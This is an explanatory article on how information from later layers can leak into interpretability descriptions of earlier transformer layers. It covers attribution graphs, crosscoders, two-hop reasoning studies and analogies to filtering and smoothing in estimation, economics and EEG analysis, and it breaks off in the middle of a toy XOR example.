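# How later computation leaks into explanations of earlier computation in neural networks

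## Upstream and downstream in a transformer, and what leakage means

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of numerical steps. Its developers choose how the network learns, but training determines what the steps do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out afterwards. A typical result describes what one part of the network does, such as recognising cities or supplying the name of a capital. Researchers can record every number the network computes in a run, and many of their tools use numbers computed after the part being studied. This often makes the descriptions clearer, but some of them wrongly attribute a later part's computation to an earlier part.

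Spotting the mistake requires knowing the order of a network's computations. Most of the relevant tools are designed for the transformer, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors: 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA 2, 80 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

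$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention part, Attn, moves information between token positions. The MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

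Each part of the transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer is the embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. Information that a layer writes there stays until a later layer deletes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A vector recorded at layer 30 can therefore contain information from both layer 3 and layer 29, with nothing to show which layer wrote which part.

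Activations are the values a network computes at a given place. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers instead look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that stand for some property of the input. A common way to find them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It converts an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, $a = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b)$, and rebuilds the vector from that list, $\hat{x} = W_{dec}a + c$. Training penalises the rebuilding error, and also penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at once.

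A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the label can be decoded from that layer. This does not explain how the network uses the information to produce an output, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. To learn how the network uses it, researchers remove an activation (ablation) or replace it with one from another run (patching), then run the rest of the network and see what changes. The larger goal is often to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out a particular computation.

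### Two orders of computation

Computation in a transformer has a depth order, from the first layer to the last, and a position order, from the first token to the last. In the usual text-generating model, attention can look back at earlier tokens but never ahead. So for a site at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, the activations that could have contributed to it all lie in the set

$$U(\ell, t) = \{(k, s) : k \le \ell,\ s \le t\}$$

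The upstream side of a site is everything at earlier layers and at the same or earlier token positions. Anything at a later layer or a later position is downstream. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds the same rule into its attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. In these graphs, a feature's input is a sum over upstream nodes.

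The two orders can disagree. In a prompt where "Dallas" comes a few tokens before "is", layer 20 at "Dallas" is earlier in the text than layer 5 at "is", but it cannot affect that layer 5 computation because layer 5 has no access to anything from layer 20. When a model is generating text, each token it produces becomes a new input, so late-layer results do reach the lowest layers at the next position, but only in the form of the chosen token.

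The order of layers limits what a model can do. To answer a question that needs two facts in sequence, the model must look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) explains that if the first fact is stored in a late block of layers, say the tenth, its result arrives too late for a second lookup in an earlier block. Storing the facts in the right order is not enough, though. In the same study, models still failed to answer two-step questions about invented facts when the first fact was forced into earlier layers than the second.

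Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a looped transformer, which feeds its output vectors through the same layers a second time. The same weights are used both early and late in the run, so "upstream" has to refer to a step in the run, not a layer's position in the stack.

### The information set, and three ways in

The information set of an explanation is everything used to make it: its inputs, the targets researchers fitted it to, and the data they used to select it. Leakage occurs when downstream information enters a description that someone presents as an account of upstream computation alone. A description of layer 5 that openly draws on the final output may be sound as a statement about the whole run, but it involves leakage if someone presents it as what layer 5 computed by itself.

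(The word has a different meaning for concept-based models, which make predictions by way of concepts that people have named. There, as in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), leakage means that a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept. No later layer need be involved.)

Later computation leaks into an explanation most visibly when the explanation is computed directly from later activations. This happens in an acausal crosscoder, a sparse model whose features may read layers later than one they describe. The causal variants in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) instead read a single layer.

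Fitting targets are harder to spot, because the finished explanation may read nothing but upstream activations. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues are sparse models of this kind. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the transcoder runs, a feature at layer 3 receives only what is present at layer 3. But training minimised the prediction error summed over all layers,

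$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

where $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the predicted one. Errors at layer 15 therefore helped to determine what the layer-3 feature responds to. Someone who checked only which activations the tool reads would miss this entirely. Labels from outside the network can have the same effect: a probe that learns to predict the correct answer to a question has, in practice, often learned from the model's output, since the two usually agree.

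Selection is the third way later computation can leak into an explanation, and it can do so without a later activation appearing in any formula. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs by keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. This is a sensible way to make a graph readable, but the early layers of a pruned graph show only what mattered for this answer. Examples can also be selected by the model's output. In one evaluation, the same researchers used only prompts where an 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly with a confidence below 80%. Their largest transcoder for that model matched its prediction in half of the cases, but that figure applies only to prompts of this kind.

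### Three kinds of claim

A claim like "layer 5 has the answer" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. Let $h$ be the activation at the site, $z$ the content in question, and $F$ all the computation downstream of the site.

A claim about an activation $h$ can mean that the network had computed $z$ by this point and that $h$ represents it. The evidence must then come from $h$ and what lies upstream of it, so the relevant quantity is $P(z \mid h)$. The claim can also mean that an observer can infer $z$ in hindsight, knowing how the run continued ($F$). The relevant quantity is then $P(z \mid h, F)$. (Estimation theory makes the same distinction between filtered and smoothed estimates.) On a causal reading, the claim is that $h$ affected what followed. If $Y(h)$ is the output and $h^*$ is a replacement activation, this is a claim about $Y(h) - Y(h^*)$, which patching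 can test.

Causal claims can properly use later information, because measuring an effect on the output requires looking at the output. The mistake is to treat evidence for a causal or hindsight claim as evidence about representation. An activation can help cause an answer that it does not contain, much as a question helps cause its answer. Conversely, a probe may decode a property that later computation never uses.

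The fact that an answer can be decoded from a network's activations is weak evidence that they represent it, unless there is a limit on how much the decoder can compute. For a fixed network, the prompt determines the whole run, so a decoder with a copy of the layers could compute the answer from the embeddings alone. In the loosest sense, the information is there before any layer has run. The more a decoder computes, the more its success is due to its own computation. This is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes.

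### How a true statement about Dallas becomes false

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Their attribution graph showed two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the Texas features, together with features for "capital", promoted the answer Austin.

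Suppose a researcher wants to describe an early feature that is active on the word "Dallas". On such prompts, the feature repeatedly activates and the model later says "Austin". Using a tool fitted to late-layer outputs, the researcher finds that the feature predicts them well and labels it "Dallas, so the capital is Austin". The label correctly describes what follows when the feature is active on this kind of prompt. The feature also helps cause the answer, since the model named other state capitals when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features. But it would be wrong to conclude from the label that the early layer had already found the capital. On the two-step route, the network at that depth has not yet computed "Texas", which it uses to reach "Austin".

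In the decisive test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". The prompt still contained Dallas, and the activations upstream of the Texas features had not changed, so those activations cannot have determined the answer by themselves.

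The model reached "Austin" partly by the two-step route and partly by a shortcut straight from Dallas, so an early contribution to "Austin" need not be entirely an artefact of the tool. The graph also came from a cross-layer transcoder, a tool fitted to later outputs, so Lindsey and colleagues treat such graphs as hypotheses. They add that some of their interventions agree with the graph by construction, and they give most weight to effects on the model's output, such as the change to Sacramento.

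Other models show a similar sequence. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They took activations from one layer at a time, inserted them into a second prompt that asks for a description, and checked whether the model named the person. For questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate person first became readable at layer 7.7 on average, at the last token of the song title. The final answer first became readable at layer 16.9 on average, at the last token of the prompt. The gap was smaller in the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, where the averages were 27.1 and 30.7. These averages probably err on the early side, because the inserted activation passes through further layers before the model names anyone,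 and those layers might finish a lookup that the original layer had only begun.

The same study also moved activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to finish the computation. This corrected up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, which fits the idea that the first step had finished too late. However, a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and the researchers could tell which pairs worked only by looking at the answers.

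Zhang and colleagues had more control because they trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts. On two-step questions, the intermediate item was present by layer 5 and the final answer emerged in later layers. To check that the model used the item, they replaced its layer-5 activation with one for the same item from a different fact. Once the model had learned to generalise, it usually still gave the right answer, whereas replacing the activation with random noise hurt performance. On one-step questions, layer 5 already held the answer, and a simple linear map was enough to get from that layer to the final one. A researcher who fitted a description of layer 5 to one-step questions and applied it to two-step questions would therefore wrongly conclude that the layer held the final answer there too.

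A description of an early site can be right to include later content. Lindsey and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because they had traced the graph back from the finished word, this finding alone could have reflected hindsight. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when they suppressed the feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, the line ended in "green". Steering at other tokens had no such effect. This shows that the early position held the later word, at least in this poem. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

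## Filtering and smoothing: estimating a past state with and without hindsight

Engineers often need to estimate something they cannot measure directly, such as a car's position from a series of noisy satellite readings. If they estimate where the car was at noon using only the readings up to noon, they get a filtered estimate. If they also use the afternoon's readings, they get a smoothed estimate.

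Let $x_t$ be the true state at time $t$ and $y_t$ the reading at that time, with readings from time 1 to time $T$. The filtered and smoothed estimates are the probability distributions

$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:t}) \quad \text{(filtered)}, \qquad p(x_t \mid y_{1:T}) \quad \text{(smoothed)}$$

Filtering and smoothing both estimate a system's state at a given moment, but smoothing also uses observations made after that moment. For a network, $P(z \mid h)$ and $P(z \mid h, F)$ differ in the same way, since only the second conditions on $F$.

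### The forward and backward passes

A filter runs forward through the readings. At each step it predicts the next state from the current estimate, then corrects the prediction with the next reading:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)\, p(x_t \mid y_{1:t})\, dx_t$$

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t+1}) \propto p(y_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1})\, p(x_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t})$$

When the state changes linearly and all the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), these distributions are Gaussian too, so a mean and a variance describe each of them completely. The forward pass is then the Kalman filter. Take a state that drifts at random, $x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t$, with readings $y_t = x_t + v_t$, where the noise terms $w$ and $v$ have variances $Q$ and $R$. If $m_t$ and $P_t$ are the filtered mean and variance, then

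$$P^-_{t+1} = P_t + Q, \qquad K_{t+1} = \frac{P^-_{t+1}}{P^-_{t+1} + R}$$

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + K_{t+1}(y_{t+1} - m_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = (1 - K_{t+1})P^-_{t+1}$$

Here $P^-_{t+1}$ is the variance of the prediction before the new reading arrives. The gain $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the new reading.

Smoothing adds a backward pass. The version that Rauch, Tung and Striebel published in 1965 starts from the last filtered estimate, which already uses every reading, and steps back through time. With a superscript $s$ for smoothed values, each step is

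$$G_t = \frac{P_t}{P^-_{t+1}}, \qquad m^s_t = m_t + G_t(m^s_{t+1} - m_t), \qquad P^s_t = P_t + G_t^2(P^s_{t+1} - P^-_{t+1})$$

The bracket in the middle formula is the difference between the smoothed estimate of the next state and the filter's prediction of it. The smoother multiplies this difference by $G_t$ and adds the result to the filter's estimate of the earlier state.

### A ship slightly off course

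Suppose $x$ is a ship's distance from its planned course, in metres. Before any reading, $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The ship then drifts to $x_2 = x_1 + w$, and each reading is $y = x + v$, where $w$ and $v$ are noise terms with variance 1. The first reading is 0 and the second is 5.

At time 1 the gain is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, so the filtered mean of $x_1$ is 0 and its variance is 0.5. The prediction for $x_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1.5. After the reading of 5, with a gain of $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$, the estimate of $x_2$ has mean 3 and variance 0.6. The backward pass then gives

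$$G_1 = \frac{0.5}{1.5} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad m^s_1 = 0 + \frac{1}{3}(3 - 0) = 1, \qquad P^s_1 = 0.5 + \frac{1}{9}(0.6 - 1.5) = 0.4$$

In hindsight, the ship was probably about a metre off course at time 1. This smoothed estimate is better than the one available at the time, with an expected squared error of 0.4 instead of 0.5. But suppose an autopilot steers to correct its own estimate of how far the ship is off course. At time 1 it had a reading of 0 and correctly did nothing. An inspector who later assumed that the autopilot had the smoothed value of 1 would wrongly conclude that it had failed to correct a deviation it had detected.

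Smoothing also makes the early state appear to predict what came next better than it does. The filtered mean of $x_1$ is $0.5y_1$ and the smoothed mean is $0.4y_1 + 0.2y_2$, so the smoothed estimate already includes part of the second reading. Over many voyages, the filtered estimate would account for 17% of the variance in the second reading, the true position at time 1 for 33%, and the smoothed estimate for 56%. A researcher who used smoothed estimates to measure how strongly the first position determines the second reading would therefore overestimate the relationship.

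### Output gaps in real time and in hindsight

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and its long-run trend. Central banks want to know the gap when they set interest rates, before any later data exist. But most studies of the gap used data that became available only later, as Orphanides and van Norden (1999) pointed out in *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*.

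Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, used eight standard methods to estimate the US output gap, the difference between output and its trend, for each quarter from 1966 to 1997. They compared real-time estimates, made from the figures available in each quarter, with final estimates made from the data available in early 2000. Depending on the method, the two had opposite signs in 22% to 49% of quarters, and the revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. With a simple linear trend, the real-time estimate for the low point of the 1975 recession was far below zero, but the final estimate for the same quarter was roughly zero.

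Smoothing causes only part of this. Statistical agencies revise their output figures, and new data also change the parameters of the economists' models. Orphanides and van Norden could separate these causes for four of the methods. The table gives the typical size (root mean square) of each kind of revision, in percentage points. These sizes do not add up to the size of the total revision.

| Model | Total revision | Smoothing instead of filtering | Parameters from the full period | Revised output figures |
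|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 2.78 | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.19 |
| Kuttner | 3.97 | 0.60 | 2.82 | 1.14 |
| Harvey–Clark | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Gerlach–Smets | 2.17 | 1.02 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

The Harvey–Clark model comes closest to the ship example. Smoothing changed its estimates by 1.44 points, which is a lot for a gap whose final values had a standard deviation of 2.17.

In the Kuttner model, hindsight enters mostly through the parameters. To measure their effect, Orphanides and van Norden computed filtered estimates with parameters fitted to the whole period. These estimates use no later output directly, but later output helped set the formula that produces them. This indirect route changed the estimates nearly five times as much as using later output directly, so a check on which data an estimate uses would have missed most of the hindsight. The early features of a cross-layer transcoder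 depend on later layers in the same indirect way.

Final estimates suit a historian who wants to know the state of the economy in 1975, but not someone judging what a central bank should have done that year or testing a policy rule that needs the current gap as an input. Using them to test such a rule introduces look-ahead bias, a familiar problem in backtests of trading strategies. Simulations suggest that a strong response to the gap could stabilise an economy if policymakers could measure the gap reliably, but Orphanides and van Norden warn that the same response to a wrong estimate can cause instability.

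Hindsight also makes the gap look better at predicting inflation. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many after-the-fact measures of the gap seemed quite useful for forecasting inflation, while real-time estimates from the same methods did much worse. The ship example would lead one to expect this, although data revisions and changing parameters probably contributed too.

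*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that an inaccurate real-time estimate can still be useful if it comes with a realistic range of uncertainty. In theory, the variance of the revision from the filtered to the smoothed estimate is the filtered variance minus the smoothed variance, or $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$ for the ship. A model can therefore be used to predict how much hindsight is likely to change its estimates. In the 2001 study, the total revisions were consistent with the stated uncertainty for the Harvey–Clark and Gerlach–Smets models, but significantly larger than the stated uncertainty for the other two.

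### Brain responses that seem to start too early

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they remove noise from recordings of brain activity. They use "filter" in another sense, for an operation that replaces each sample of a signal $s$ with a weighted sum of nearby samples:

$$\tilde{s}(t) = \sum_n g_n\, s(t - n)$$

A causal filter has weights only for $n \ge 0$, so it uses only present and past samples. An acausal filter also has weights for negative $n$, so it uses future samples too. It therefore resembles smoothing in the estimation sense, even though it is called a filter. A common way to build one is to run a causal filter forward through the recording and then backward, which cancels the delay that a single pass would cause.

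The drawback is that a response can spread backward in time. In *Filters*, de Cheveigné and Nelken (2019) use idealised signals to show how an acausal filter can make a brain response appear to begin before the event that caused it. Researchers might mistake this for an unusually fast response, or for a sign that the brain had predicted the event.

This error can be convincing in real recordings. In *Detection of Near-Threshold Sounds is Independent of EEG Phase*, Zoefel and Heil (2013) played 20 listeners tones so faint that they noticed only about half of them. The experiment tested whether detection depended on the phase of slow brain waves (1 to 4 cycles per second), meaning where the waves were in their cycle when the tone began. With a causal filter, listeners detected about 50% of the tones at every phase. When the researchers ran the same filter forward and backward, detection seemed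 to vary from about 40% at the worst phase to 60% at the best.

The difference came from the brain's response to the tone. Tones that listeners detected produced a much larger response over the next half-second than tones they missed, and the acausal filter spread part of that response back to the moment of onset. The measured phase at onset therefore partly reflected whether the listener had heard the tone. Zoefel and Heil confirmed this by simulating 20,000 brain signals in which phase had no effect on detection. After they added the average responses to heard and missed tones, the acausal filter again produced a false dependence on phase. Several earlier studies had used similar methods and reported effects of similar size. Their methods could have produced those effects, though this does not prove the effects false.

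The same acausal method gave no false effect for faster waves of 7 to 12 cycles per second, probably because the brain's response to the tone was mostly slower than that. Later data were available in both cases, but distorted the result only when they overlapped with the quantity the researchers were measuring.

The size of the timing error is also in dispute. A review by VanRullen reported that filtering could shift the start of a response by tens or even hundreds of milliseconds in simulated data. Widmann and Schröger (2012), in *Filter Effects and Filter Artifacts in the Analysis of Electrophysiological Data*, replied that the review had used a poor filter and that better ones reduced the shift to about 4 to 12 milliseconds. They also pointed out that causal filters delay signals and distort their phase, and recommended using such filters only to find when a response starts or where theory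 requires causality.

A few milliseconds can still matter when one stage of processing quickly follows another. Sound reaches the brainstem before the cortex, so researchers use the timing of a response to tell which one produced it. According to *Auditory Brainstem Responses to Continuous Natural Speech in Human Listeners*, an acausal filter could let a cortical peak at 25 milliseconds affect the waveform at 6 milliseconds, when the brainstem responds. Researchers could then attribute later cortical activity to the brainstem, much as they might attribute a later layer's computation to an early layer of a neural network.

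Acausal filters can also spoil a prediction test. *Network modeling of dynamic brain interactions predicts emergence of neural information* predicted activity at one moment from activity at earlier moments. It used causal filters because an acausal filter would have copied part of the later activity into the earlier data used to predict it.

### Later layers add computation, not information

Later data improved the estimate of the ship's state because the first reading was noisy. If the first instrument had been perfect, its reading would have fixed $x_1$, and no later reading could have improved the estimate. A network is like a ship with perfect instruments because a researcher can record its activations exactly.

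Let $H_\ell$ be the full state after layer $\ell$, meaning the residual streams at all token positions. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, each layer is a deterministic function of the one before, $H_{\ell+1} = f_{\ell+1}(H_\ell)$. For any property $z$, whether it concerns the prompt, the world or the model's answer, it follows that

$$p(z \mid H_\ell, H_{\ell+1}, \dots, H_L) = p(z \mid H_\ell)$$

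where $L$ is the last layer. The filtered and smoothed estimates are identical.

Information theory gives the same result. The Shannon mutual information $I(z; H)$ measures how much $H$ reduces uncertainty about $z$ for an observer with unlimited computing power. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on $H$ can increase it, so $I(z; H_{\ell+1}) \le I(z; H_\ell)$. By this measure, a model's early layers have at least as much information about its answer as the late ones.

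If the observer has limited computing power, this is consistent with the experiments of Biran and colleagues, in which answers became readable only in later layers. Later layers contain the results of calculations that an observer of the early layers would still have to do. Someone who uses the later layers to explain the earlier ones gets those results without doing the calculations.

### Usable information

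*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea. Its example is a message encrypted with a public key, where breaking the encryption would take enormous computation. The encrypted text contains all the Shannon information in the original, but a reader with ordinary computing power learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the text therefore adds usable information but no Shannon information.

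To measure this, one first chooses a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that the observer may use. Given an input $x$, a predictor $f$ assigns a probability $f[x](z)$ to each possible value of $z$. The family must also let the observer ignore the input, written $\varnothing$. The uncertainty that remains with the best allowed predictor is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](z)\right]$$

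and the usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that the input makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, $\mathcal{V}$-information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear regression explains. The score of a linear probe is thus a measure of usable information. Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate $\mathcal{V}$-information from a limited number of examples, provided $\mathcal{V}$ is not too complex.

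A small example shows how a layer can raise usable information. Suppose an early layer records whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural as $a = +1$ or $-1$, and does the same for the verb as $b$. All four combinations are equally common. The product $z = ab$ gives whether the subject and verb agree. The early layer has one bit of Shannon information about agreement, since $a$ and $b$ together determine it. But a linear classifier that sees $a$ and $b$ can do no better than guess, because neither number alone makes agreement more or less likely, so no weighting of the two helps. The usable information for linear classifiers is therefore 0 bits. It rises to 1 bit if a later layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the result.

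A conditional version measures what the later layer adds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes it as the information in one variable that is usable beyond what another provides. For an early layer $\ell$ and a later layer $m$, this is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H_m \to z \mid H_\ell) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid H_\ell) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid H_\ell, H_m)$$

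In the agreement example, this quantity is 1 bit, although the corresponding Shannon quantity is zero. It also measures how much information leaks. If a tool with access to layer $m$ labels an early feature "subject and verb agree", the label contains one bit that a linear reader could not get from the early layer.

The result depends on $\mathcal{V}$. If the family includes predictors that can multiply $a$ by $b$, the early layer scores 1 bit and the later layer adds nothing. A claim that layer 5 "contains" an answer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family of predictors. Linear predictors are a reasonable default because attention and MLP blocks begin by taking linear combinations of the residual stream, but their later operations are nonlinear.

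The analogy with the ship therefore has to change. Hindsight brought new evidence about the ship's past state, so the smoothed estimate described that state better. When the full state of a layer is on record, hindsight adds only what the network went on to compute from that state, which cannot improve the description of the state itself.

### Single positions and sampled tokens

Researchers rarely study the full state of a layer. They usually look at the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at one token position, and in that case later layers can bring in new information. Attention brings in material from earlier positions, which makes the next activation a function of several:

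$$h_{\ell+1,t} = g(h_{\ell,1}, \dots, h_{\ell,t})$$

If the subject's number is stored at one position and the verb's number at a later one, the activation at the verb initially has no information about whether they agree, even for an observer with unlimited computing power. After attention copies the subject's number there, the activation has one bit. Similarly, in the prompt about Dallas, the embedding of the final word "is" contains nothing about Texas or Austin. Using late activations at that position to describe early ones may therefore attribute facts to the early ones that had not yet arrived. This is a more serious error than attributing the results of unfinished computation to them, because no observer could have recovered those facts from the early activations.

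Smoothing can help when the recording of a state is incomplete. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation only approximately, so its features are like a noisy reading of the true state. Later activations may contain information that the autoencoder missed, and a tool that reads them, such as an acausal crosscoder, could in principle describe the early state more accurately. It could equally add the results of later computation to that description. A researcher can tell which has happened by checking the original early activation, which is still on record, whereas economists cannot check their estimates against the true output gap.

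Sampled tokens add information that no earlier activation had. The full state up to position $t$ determines the model's probabilities for the next token, but in ordinary use the token itself is drawn at random from them. If two words each have a probability of one half, the choice between them adds one bit. All activations at later positions can depend on the chosen token. This randomness corresponds to the drift $w$ in the ship example.

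An explanation of position $t$ that draws on activations from later positions may describe an outcome that was not yet determined at $t$. But the state at $t$ can already make one continuation far more likely than the others, as the "rabbit" features did at the line break of the poem. A researcher can distinguish these cases by sampling the continuation from position $t$ many times. If the model writes "rabbit" in nearly every run, the state at $t$ largely determined the word. If it writes "rabbit" in half the runs and "habit" in the other half, a label that mentions only "rabbit" reflects which word happened to be sampled.

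## Feature dictionaries that read later layers

A sparse autoencoder describes one layer at a time, but a transformer's residual stream carries a feature through many layers, so separate autoencoders find the same feature again at each layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two features that persist through several layers and combine to form a third along the way. In this example, per-layer autoencoders would list 13 features, although the network has only three. Neighbouring layers might also build a feature jointly, in which case no single layer contains all of it.

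A crosscoder is a sparse model with one shared list of features for several layers. In its basic form, it takes the activations of all those layers as input, so it directly uses later activations to describe earlier ones.

### Inside a crosscoder

Let $a^\ell$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ for one token. The encoder multiplies each layer's activation by a matrix of its own, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function):

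$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{enc}\, a^{\ell} + b_{enc}\Big)$$

Each feature $i$ therefore has a single strength $f_i$ for the whole stack of layers. The decoder rebuilds every layer from the same list of strengths, $\hat{a}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{dec} f + b^{\ell}_{dec}$, and training minimises

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert a^{\ell} - \hat{a}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \lVert W^{\ell}_{dec,i} \rVert$$

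The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps the features sparse by penalizing each feature's strength times the total length (norm) of its decoder vectors. The penalty therefore grows with each layer a feature helps to reconstruct. It does not apply to the encoder, so a feature can read any layer without increasing the penalty.

The encoder computes the strength $f_i$ as a sum that includes a contribution from the last layer, and the decoder uses that strength to rebuild the first layer. In estimation terms, the rebuilt first layer is a smoothed estimate, because it uses information from a later layer. Leakage occurs if someone concludes from the decoder that the network had computed the feature by layer 1.

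The main variants differ in what a feature may read and what it must rebuild or predict:

| Variant | A feature reads | It helps to rebuild or predict |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later layers |
| Strictly causal (cross-layer transcoder) | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

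Acausal crosscoders are still used. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes one that reconstructs activations at 17 points in a small story-writing model. The goal was to turn the crosscoder into a mathematical proof about the model's performance, which requires a single list of features for all layers. Using later layers is legitimate in this case because the proof is about the model's whole computation.

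### The price of causality

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. At large compute budgets, however, training the crosscoder to the same loss took about twice as much computation as training the autoencoders.

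The researchers then plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features across the layers. For most features, the norm peaked at one layer and fell on either side, often so gradually that it was substantial at most or all layers. Several layers might build such a feature together or, as the researchers noted, one layer might produce it and the next might amplify it.

They also trained a weakly causal crosscoder. It used computation slightly more efficiently than the acausal crosscoder and slightly less efficiently than the autoencoders, but it needed 3 to 4 times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to do equally well.

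It would be wrong to read this factor as the amount of leakage. An acausal feature can combine several imperfect views of the same content, which is a legitimate advantage, and it can also use results that the network computes later. The experiment did not separate the two. (Lindsey and colleagues present all these results as preliminary.)

The researchers varied the number of neighbouring layers a crosscoder covers, from one to all 18. Performance changed fairly steadily as this window widened, and no size stood out as the best compromise. A crosscoder restricted to a few layers is still acausal within its window.

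In a smaller experiment with a causal design, features read only the residual stream before an MLP but had to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups by decoder norm: features of the input alone, features of both, and new features of the output alone. Because the encoder had no access to the output, the researchers could trace the new features back to features of the input. One new feature was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for particular words of this kind.

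Even so, a causal crosscoder can misrepresent the intermediate steps of a computation. Suppose one feature reads layer 1 and writes to all later layers, and a feature at layer 10 responds to it. A researcher can then attribute the layer-10 feature directly to layer 1, leaving out anything the layers in between may have computed. Lindsey and colleagues like the simplicity of this, but warn that the resulting causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

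If researchers add a crosscoder's remaining errors back in, the simplified model predicts exactly the same activations as the network at every layer. Even then, it can describe the network's actual steps less accurately than a description in terms of neurons does.

### A conjunction that seems to arrive early

A toy calculation shows how an acausal crosscoder can move a result to an earlier layer. It is an illustration, not an experiment. The network receives four bits and computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$, where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Layer 0 has four neurons, one for each way an XOR can be true:

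$$n_1 = a \wedge \neg b, \quad n_2 = \neg a \wedge b, \quad n_3 = c \wedge \neg d, \quad n_4 = \neg c \wedge d$$

Layer 1 has a single neuron, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 - 1)$. At most one neuron of each pair can be active, so the sum reaches 2 only when both XORs are true. Then $y$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. No neuron in layer 0 responds to the conjunction, since each depends on only two of the four bits.

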